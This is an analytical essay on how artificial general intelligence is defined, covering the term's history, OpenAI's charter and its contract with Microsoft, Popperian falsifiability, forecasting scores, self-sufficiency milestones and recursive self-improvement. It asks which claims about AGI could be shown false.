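# How AGI is defined, and whether such definitions can be falsified

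## What AGI means and what it takes to falsify a claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess engine, which may beat every human at one task but can do nothing else. Researchers and companies agree on little beyond that. They differ over which people the AI has to match, on what work, and whether it must act without supervision, improve itself or transform the economy. They even disagree about whether it already exists.

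The definition of AGI matters because people make large predictions about it, for example that it will arrive by a certain year, improve itself at a runaway pace, or upend society within months. Critics charge that believers treat whatever happens as support for these predictions. To judge that charge, we need to know what each prediction rules out, which depends on what its author means by AGI.

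### From a research field to a milestone

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference, which the AI evaluation group METR dates to November 1997. Gubrud feared that fully automated arms production would make arms races unstable. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

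Hardly anyone noticed, and the term used today has a separate origin. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel admitted that he found the name short on pizazz but had no better one. The book came out in 2007. Goertzel never took the words to be precise. He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

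The vagueness did little harm at first. Legg had no clear definition in mind and felt no need for one, because he was thinking of AGI "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact", as AIPressRoom's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence* quotes him. A field of study doesn't need a criterion for when it has been achieved. But people online soon began to ask when we would have AGI. In a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg said that this turned the name of a field into the name of "a category of artifacts". Such a category needs a definition, and he wondered aloud whether he should have supplied one.

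OpenAI's 2018 charter included a definition of AGI based on autonomy and economically valuable work, and the company later wrote AGI into its contract with Microsoft. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, traces what followed. Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, but the contract didn't clearly define AGI. In October 2025 the companies added a panel of independent experts to check any such declaration, and in April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with calendar dates. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

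The definition of AGI had also been narrowing. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term once covered any task a human can do, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed it to tasks done at a computer, and more recently some have narrowed it again to most of the economically valuable ones. There may be good reasons for each change, but *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence* describes the temptation to reach the goal by making the definition easier to meet.

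### Behaviour, workings, effects

It helps to sort definitions of AGI by what someone must examine to apply them: what a system does, how it works inside, or how its use affects the world.

Legg defines "minimal AGI" by behaviour, as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Meredith Ringel Morris and other DeepMind researchers, who proposed graded levels of AGI in 2023, chose to focus on what an AI can do rather than how it does it. Morris told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*) that the "how" raises important scientific questions, but that the team wanted something practical.

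Others think intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind a well-known series of reasoning tests, argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. On this view, two systems could give identical answers and only one of them be intelligent, so an examiner has to know what each had seen in training. In Musser's September 2026 survey of opinion, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach makes a similar demand, that a truly intelligent system should learn better than we do from far less reading. According to the same article, some people now use "AGI" to ask whether a machine is conscious, but no agreed observation would settle that question.

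Some people, as Legg describes them, first expected AGI to transform society and then came to define it by that effect, for instance by economic growth. A laboratory test cannot show that a system meets such a definition. That requires economic data, which depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions. A system could meet Legg's definition for years while slow firms or strict laws kept it from meeting an economic one. Legg accepts this gap. He reasons that a typical person is not an Einstein, so a machine that does what typical people do need not revolutionise anything.

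Many definitions combine different kinds of criteria. Gubrud's compares the hardware with a brain, describes an ability to reason, and adds usefulness in industry and war. Anyone who relies on such a definition should state whether a system must meet every criterion. Otherwise, they can always excuse a failure on one by pointing to a success on another.

### What Popper asked of a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous. In *Science*, the first chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalled the Vienna of 1919, where his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler for how much their theories could explain. Popper came to see this explanatory power as a weakness. His example was a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could explain both by feelings of inferiority,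 since the first man needed to prove that he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have counted against the theory.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly displaced in photographs taken during an eclipse. If the photographs had definitely shown no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. Popper cared about that risk. A statement is falsifiable if it can conflict with some possible observation, whether or not anyone ever makes that observation. The more a theory rules out, the more testable it is.

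Popper did not think that unfalsifiable ideas were meaningless or worthless. Nearly all scientific theories, he wrote, began as myths and became testable later. A testable theory can also become unfalsifiable. Some of Marx's early predictions were testable and failed, and his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. For this reason Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Forecasters today call such conditions resolution criteria, which state in writing and in advance what will count as the forecast coming true.

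Philosophers still disagree about how useful falsifiability is. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, argues that it has never separated science from pseudoscience and never will. Even if Norton is right, one can still ask the narrower question of whether a particular forecast about AI could turn out wrong.

### Definitions and claims

A definition of AGI cannot be falsified, because it is a decision about how to use a word, and such decisions are neither true nor false. The common remark that AGI is unfalsifiable is true in this sense, and harmless. One may complain that Legg's threshold is too low or too hard to apply, but no experiment could refute it. Statements that use the word to describe the world, such as "AGI will exist by 2030" or "AGI will improve itself within months", are claims that can be wrong.

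People arguing about AGI often disagree about what the word means while believing that they disagree about the facts. In 2023 Microsoft researchers announced "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model did and disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. More testing could not have done much to resolve that disagreement. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement over timelines to definitions, and Legg says that when he questions people whose dates differ from his, he sometimes finds that he agrees with them about what will happen.

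A definition can also make a claim impossible to falsify. Some people, thinking of the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, define AGI as AI that rapidly improves itself. If the speaker uses that definition, "AGI will improve itself within months" is true by definition and isn't a prediction. Only the separate claim that such a system will exist could turn out to be false. If the speaker defines AGI by its behaviour, the sentence is a prediction, but someone still has to specify when the months start. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, so on his usage the months ended long ago, while on Bach's they have not begun.

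### Dates, and words that stretch

The claim "AGI will exist some day" can be verified but not falsified. Building one AGI would verify it, but if nobody has built one by the year 3000, its defender can still ask for more time. The forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons* quotes Popper's own example of such a claim, the theory that some finite sequence of Latin couplets, pronounced in the right way at the right time and place, will summon the Devil. One success would prove this theory, but no number of failures could disprove it, because there are always other verses to try. The opposite claim, "AGI will never exist", could be refuted by a single AGI but not established by any amount of waiting.

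Adding a date makes it possible to falsify the claim that AGI will exist, because the search for AGI then has an end. "AGI will exist by the end of 2030" is false if there is still no AGI on 1 January 2031. It also helps to describe in detail what to look for. Chemists looked in vain for element 72 while they knew little more than that it ought to exist. After Niels Bohr worked out some of the properties it should have, they found it and named it hafnium.

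But a deadline does not make a claim falsifiable if the meaning of "AGI" can change. Shortly before the Astra release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *TIME* that the company was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI, according to Huxiu. The deadline is exact, but the test is whether Altman is willing to use the word for a system that outsiders may not be able to see. Popper called it a "soothsayer's trick" to predict so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail. People can do this without meaning to, and sceptics can do it too. Someone who predicted "no AGI before 2030" can respond to each new system by asking for a little more generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that, in research generally, unclear goals make it easier to interpret results after the fact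 as support for whatever one hoped to show.

The remedy is an operational definition, which names the procedure for deciding whether something meets it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) finds fewer of these than one might hope among the many definitions of AGI. Legg offers one that starts by testing the AI on a large suite of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which typical human performance is known. If the AI fails any of them, it is not AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to find another cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot, and may look inside the system while searching. If they find one, the AI fails, and if they give up, it is AGI for most practical purposes.

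Legg makes a positive verdict possible by agreeing to stop testing after two months. The claim "This system can do every cognitive thing people typically do" covers an open-ended list, so a single failure would refute it, but no number of successes would prove it.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the idea of a human level because humans vary enormously, and there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of resources. These points are correct, but they seem to me to be reasons to choose and write down a reference group, a task list and a budget, rather than proof that this can't be done.

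The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports Legg's forecast of even odds on minimal AGI by 2028. Legg is a careful forecaster, but even his forecast doesn't specify whether "by 2028" includes 2028, who picks the test tasks, who sits on the testing team, or whether an unreleased model counts. Good resolution criteria settle such questions before anyone knows which answers would favor their side.

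### Testing a probability

Legg's forecast raises a further difficulty because it is a probability. He gave minimal AGI an even chance of arriving in time, so the forecast is consistent with either outcome. No single outcome can contradict a probability other than 0 or 100 percent.

One can test a forecaster's record over many questions. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Answering 50 percent to every question gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens, and Legg's forecast on its own will get the same score.

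Suppose a forecaster gives 90 percent to each of a hundred events and sixty of them happen. The squared error is 0.01 for each of the sixty hits and 0.81 for each of the forty misses. The average is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by giving every event 50 percent. If the events were independent and the 90 percent figures correct, the chance of sixty or fewer happening would be less than one in a trillion. Few people would go on trusting the forecaster after that, even though the result does not strictly refute the forecasts.

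The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a forecaster's predictions against many arrivals. The nearest substitute is the forecaster's record on shorter-range questions, such as benchmark scores, the length of tasks that AI can finish, or company revenues. These are far from independent, since one surprise in the pace of AI can move them all together.

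Anyone who bases a claim on a definition of AGI should say what observation, by what date, would show the claim to be wrong. Legg's claim about minimal AGI would be wrong if, on the date he named, there were still a cognitive task that people can typically do and no AI can. Such a test is harder to specify when the definition includes autonomy, because someone must first decide how much human help a system can have and still count as autonomous.

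## Definitions based on autonomy and economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and people still use that definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said that the model probably marked the onset of AGI, Franzen (2026) quoted the charter in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* to explain the claim.

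The same system can pass or fail OpenAI's definition depending on several choices that OpenAI left to whoever applies it. This makes the definition harder to check than it sounds, even though statisticians try to measure all the things it mentions: people, work and economic value.

### What the charter does not specify

People can supervise an AI by setting its goals, approving its steps or checking its results. OpenAI did not say how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need, and its leaders have not always used that phrase. *The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post by Brockman and Sutskever, gives the same definition but with "automated systems" instead. A payroll program is automated, but few people would call it highly autonomous. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy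 or work.

Autonomy could also mean either what a system can do alone or what its owners let it do alone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a May 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on the environment people build for it. For example, an AI that prepares a bank's payments without ever making a mistake is capable of working alone, but it does not do so if the bank makes a clerk approve every payment.

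Autonomy alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can put an AI in charge. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco on its own, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the first four months. To meet the definition, a system has to work autonomously and outperform people at the same work. An AI that runs a shop alone but badly, and drafts contracts well but only under a lawyer's supervision, does not meet the definition in either job.

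The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. An AI might outperform the average bookkeeper but not the best one. It might also do worse work than either at a hundredth of the cost, and OpenAI did not say whether to judge performance by quality, speed or cost. Readers interpret the definition differently. Narayanan and Kapoor insert the word "all" in brackets, so that the AI has to outperform all humans. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. Unlike the charter, that version accepts an AI that only matches humans, and it leaves out physical work.

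The humans being compared with an AI may also use AI. If an accountant with an AI assistant does better work than the assistant alone, it is unclear whether the AI has outperformed accountants. It may have outperformed those who work without AI, but there may soon be too few of them for a useful comparison.

Whether AI outperforms humans at "most" work also depends on how work is counted. If every job consists of ten equal tasks and AI can do nine of them, it can do 90 percent of all tasks but no whole job. Counting by hours and counting by pay can also give different answers. Suppose eighty people earn $20 an hour, twenty earn $100, and all work the same hours. The twenty work a fifth of the hours but earn $2,000 of the group's $3,600 hourly pay, or about 56 percent. If AI outperforms only those twenty, it outperforms humans at most work by pay but not by hours.

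### Which year's work?

A definition that refers to "most work" also needs to specify a date, because the work people pay for changes, partly in response to AI. Economists who measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods have a similar problem, since they have to decide whether to keep the old basket or update it to match what people buy now.

In an invented example, employers in 2018 spend $100 on work, $60 of it on tasks that AI later learns to do better than people and $40 on everything else. For simplicity, whatever employers pay for a task counts as wages, even when a machine does it. Once AI takes over the first group of tasks, competition cuts their price from $60 to $10. If the rest still costs $40, employers spend $50 in all, and the AI's tasks make up 20 percent of today's wages.

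The system counts as AGI on the 2018 basket of work, where it outperforms people at 60 percent, but not on today's basket, where it outperforms them at 20 percent. Its abilities are the same in both calculations. It fails on today's basket because it did the older tasks so well that they became cheap.

The result depends on how buyers respond to the lower price. Let *s* be the tasks' original share of wages, *p* the new price as a fraction of the old, and *q* the new volume as a multiple of the old. If spending on other work stays the same, the new share is *spq* / (*spq* + 1 − *s*). In the example, *s* is 0.6, *p* is 1/6 and *q* is 1, which gives 0.1/0.5, or 20 percent. If buyers responded to the lower price by buying six times as much, *q* would be 6 and the share would stay at 60 percent.

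Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target" because, as automated tasks lose value, people move to tasks that AI cannot yet do. If "work" means only what people still do for pay, AI could keep failing the test for as long as people find something else to do. A sceptic who defines work this way is therefore unlikely ever to have to concede that AGI has been achieved.

An old basket of work has the opposite fault. Most people in 1800 worked the land, and a combine harvester far outperforms a person with a scythe. Measured against the work of 1800, machines might have met the economic half of the charter definition long before anyone built a computer. Neither basket is the correct one, but a forecaster who names a basket and its year in advance can't switch to the other after seeing the results. For the charter definition, a natural choice would be 2018, the year the charter was published.

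### A fact about the world

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that whether AI outperforms people at most work depends at least as much on what firms and governments do as on the AI. For example, they argue that no AI can do the whole of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, because the job sometimes involves large experiments on people, which society should not and will not let an AI run by itself. They admit that this example is extreme but think virtually every job has similar bottlenecks.

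They conclude that the charter definition describes "a property of the state of the world", not of an AI system. They call it a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs, because that means looking for the property in the wrong kind of thing. They also doubt that anyone can simulate working life realistically enough to test a system. They think we will find out whether AI can do most work only after firms have tried to use it everywhere, which they expect to take decades.

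Some evidence suggests that laboratory results can mislead in this way. OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it soon after its release, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Either the tasks left out something important about real jobs or firms were slow to use what the models could do, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

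The category-error argument works if "outperform" means that AI is actually doing the work, and doing it better. It is weaker if the word means that AI could do so, because an ability can exist without being used and can be tested on a sample. Employers could pick a few hundred jobs at random and give an AI a three-month trial in each. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that an office designed for people would make the AI look worse than it is, but we would still learn a good deal from such trials without having to wait for the whole economy. A law against unsupervised medical experiments shows only that an AI is not allowed to do the researcher's job, not that it is unable to.

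Claims about AGI can still be falsified even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right. Forecasts of next year's unemployment rate are also about the state of the world, and they often turn out wrong. Similarly, someone might claim that by the end of 2030 AI will do more than half of the work people did for pay in 2018, weighted by 2018 wages. If surveys then put the share at 30 percent, the claim would be false.

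The refutation would come late, since someone has to collect the data first. It also wouldn't show whether the AI was too weak or the firms were too slow to adopt it. Even if a forecaster were right to blame the firms, the forecast would still have failed. Anyone who wants to predict what AI will be capable of, regardless of how firms use it, should say so beforehand and describe the trials that would settle whether the prediction was right.

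The two readings give very different results today. If the charter definition requires AI to be doing most work already, an observer in December 2026 can reject any claim that AGI exists, because people still do most of the work that employers pay for. On this reading, the claim about Astra would have been false on the day OpenAI made it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI was giving the model to a limited set of organisations first and to paying customers in the following days.

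If the definition only requires that AI could do most work, whether a system qualifies depends on which humans, tasks and baskets are chosen. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not make those choices. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". If all users may apply their own standards, a user who finds that Astra can't do their job has not refuted Brockman.

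### When money depended on the definition

Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to want a more precise definition of AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The companies therefore needed to know when technology would stop being "pre-AGI", because Microsoft's rights would end at that point. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter.

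The 2019 contract, a 36-page commercial agreement, became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract used the charter's definition almost word for word, but changed "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". The change matters a little because many narrow programs, each better than people at one trade, might together satisfy the charter's definition, whereas the contract required a single system to do it all.

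A later agreement, from 2023, added a profit threshold. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to wording much like the charter's, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

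Accountants can measure profit, but the reported condition concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to judge whether a system could earn money that it had not yet earned. Profit is also a poor guide to general intelligence. A company might make $100 billion from narrow AI that places advertisements. Another might build a machine that can do any job and earn little from it, because competitors soon sell the same thing for less. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the condition had required actual profits, Microsoft could have concluded from OpenAI's finances alone that AGI was years away.

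The sum may not have been fixed, either. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial Defends Partnership With OpenAI* describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that set a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. The target was to increase with inflation and by another 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to more than double it after four increases. If the AGI threshold included this target, the threshold would have risen every year for reasons unrelated to AI.

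Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would decide too early. On 28 October OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced the agreement that introduced the expert panel. If the panel found that OpenAI had reached AGI, the revenue-sharing arrangement would end, and so would Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not OpenAI reached AGI before then.

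The panel took the final decision away from a company that stood to gain from one answer. However, The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not say who would sit on it, what criteria they would use or what AGI meant. Under the announced terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI still controlled when the question came up. The panel could reach a verdict, but outsiders had no claim to test because they couldn't know in advance what the experts would accept.

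OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that their agreement had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the two companies had amended the agreement. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive.

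The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Brockman supported that reading in September, when he told reporters that the term no longer served as a contractual trigger. The day before the amendment, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, this time without defining AGI.

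The companies' choice of dates doesn't necessarily mean that nobody can write a usable definition. They said they wanted simplicity and predictability, and a date offers both even to people who have a good definition of AGI. Still, in seven years the two companies went from a phrase to a sum of money to a panel, and ended up with dates, which anyone can check but which don't depend on what AI can do.

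### AI that could manage without us

Some writers have tried to make the definition less vague by setting a much higher bar. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting at METR, disputed Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that people could do useful cognitive things the model could not, such as managing a vending machine at a profit. But she did not find the dispute very interesting. She wrote that different people can easily interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways.

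She proposed another milestone, "a completely self-sufficient AI population", which consists of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them. To qualify, the AIs would have to be able to keep multiplying indefinitely if all humans died at once.

This would take far more than office work. The AIs would have to use robots to maintain their electricity supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could make some extra copies by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would then have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. As materials ran short, they would have to find substitutes, which would require new science.

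Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, posted a similar definition in December 2024. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he defined AGI as AI powerful enough to carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had been loaded into robot bodies. He admitted that this is very difficult to measure, according to Coinlive's report of the same post. He thought the definition captured the difference people sense between the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly needs human input, and a self-sufficient form of life.

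Buterin supplies the robot bodies in his thought experiment, so his definition is mostly about ability. Cotra requires the robots, mines and factories to exist already. An AI that could run a power station would not count if people still ran all the power stations and the electricity would fail before the AI could build robots. Her milestone is therefore a fact about the world in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize, but she considers that an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay of decades, though for the economy as a whole. One could test her expectation by measuring the time between the first convincing trial of AI at each stage of chip production and its routine use there.

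It would be hard to confirm that an AI population was self-sufficient, because the direct test would require every human to die. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and no one is sure how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. But it is easy to show that a population is *not* self-sufficient, by finding one essential step that only people can do and that the AIs could not learn before the power ran out. In December 2026, people still build and repair the power stations, mines and chip factories, and no robot workforce is ready to replace them. An observer can therefore reject the claim that AGI exists in Cotra's or Buterin's sense without settling any of the arguments about the charter.

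Cotra later described the approach to self-sufficiency in smaller steps. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the three milestones from her April 2026 post. A sector reaches *adequacy* when removing all the humans would reduce its output by less than 100 percent, so that machines can "just barely" produce something alone. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise its productivity. In an invented sector that produces 100 units a year with people and AI together, the milestones might look like this:

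| Output with people and AI | Output with people alone | Output with AI alone | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | none |
| 100 | 60 | 5 | adequacy |
| 100 | 60 | 70 | parity |
| 100 | 60 | 105 | supremacy |

These definitions settle much of what the charter left vague. They require total autonomy, because no people are left to supervise the AI. Parity compares everyone in the sector working without AI to all of the sector's AI working without people, so it doesn't matter whether the AI beats an average worker or the best one. Each claim concerns a single sector, so "most work" doesn't need to be defined either. Cotra applies the definitions to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything from chip factories to power plants.

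The test for parity does not specify how long the sector has to adjust after losing its AI. A firm that lost its AI overnight might be helpless for a week but back to its old methods within a year, so the same AI could pass the test in the first week and fail it after twelve months. A forecast about parity should therefore state the adjustment period.

Some of these claims are easy to reject at present. AI production has not reached adequacy if the supply of new chips would stop without people. A firm whose staff lowered its output could gain by sending them home, so firms that keep hiring people when no law requires it are evidence against supremacy. Adequacy in office work or research is harder to rule out because any output above zero is enough. A company could test this by letting AI run a project for some months without human intervention.

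In January Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. If chip production still depends on people in early 2036, that will count against her judgement without strictly refuting it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, believes that such a population might never exist. His position is harder to falsify, because "might never" is compatible with one existing next year.

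Cotra also expects that a self-sufficient AI civilisation would quickly train much more capable AI and so set off an intelligence explosion. She left this out of her definition because she wanted a minimal threshold, so it remains a separate prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

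## Definitions based on recursive self-improvement

Unlike Cotra, some people define AGI to include self-improvement, so a system that can't make better AI isn't AGI. The idea is older than the term AGI, and people have stated it in versions that lead to quite different predictions.

### From Good to Anthropic

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham's survey of definitions opens with this passage.

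Good defined the machine by what it can do and then predicted what would follow, so his prediction could prove false. Engineers might build an ultraintelligent machine, have it design a successor, and find the successor hardly any better. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good also expected the machine by 2000. No such machine existed by then, so Good was wrong about the timing, but this did not test his claim about what the machine would do.

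The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), and may have coined it. In the 2007 book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Under this definition, an AI designed for that purpose is a seed AI even if it never improves itself. Yudkowsky added that "true recursive self-improvement" appears only after the AI has acquired significant general intelligence. Unless someone specifies beforehand how much is significant, a defender of this claim can explain any system's failure to improve itself recursively by saying that it wasn't general enough yet.

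Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless a "defeater" intervenes, there will be AI, then AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that.

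The last step produces the explosion. If people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and it is correspondingly better at design, it can build a machine that surpasses it by the same amount, and so on. Chalmers calls the underlying assumption the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

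How far self-improvement can raise intelligence depends heavily on that thesis. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started it. But Chalmers also considers a case in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case, even an endless series of generations would raise intelligence only about 21 percent above the starting point.

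Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban. He points out that his conclusion would have been nearly trivial if he had counted anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater. He also suggests reading "soon after" as "within decades". His last premise would therefore be false if AI+ existed, its owners spent many decades trying to improve on it, no defeater stopped them, and AI++ never came.

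This test is weakest when limited resources could explain a lack of progress. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry between circumstances that keep a system from using a capacity (defeaters) and circumstances that show it never had the capacity. If a shortage of chips stopped progress, a defender could call the shortage a defeater, while a sceptic could treat it as a refutation.

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark defined RSI differently in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They wrote that Anthropic had not reached RSI and that it was not inevitable. Their definition doesn't mention a growth rate, so a company that automated all of its AI research would have achieved RSI even if the machines worked no faster than the staff they replaced.

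### Three meanings of one term

In a note about their later work on the subject, two METR researchers distinguish three uses of "RSI". Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it for any feedback in which AI's abilities help make better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy.

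RSI in the sense of any feedback is already happening, so anyone who says today that it is coming predicts nothing new. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses the term this broadly and gives examples going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks.

Exponential growth means growth by the same percentage every year. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising. There is some evidence of this in AI. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. But companies were also adding researchers and chips during those years, so AI's own contribution may not have caused the speed-up. Nobody has shown the more interesting claim, that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

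Full autonomy had not arrived when Favaro and Clark wrote, so forecasts of it are real predictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI model "fully training its successor" by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. Clark's own newsletter, as quoted by Cunningham, describes the milestone as a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". These are different events. If Anthropic had such a system in 2028 but kept its researchers in charge, the newsletter's forecast could come true while the Axios version failed.

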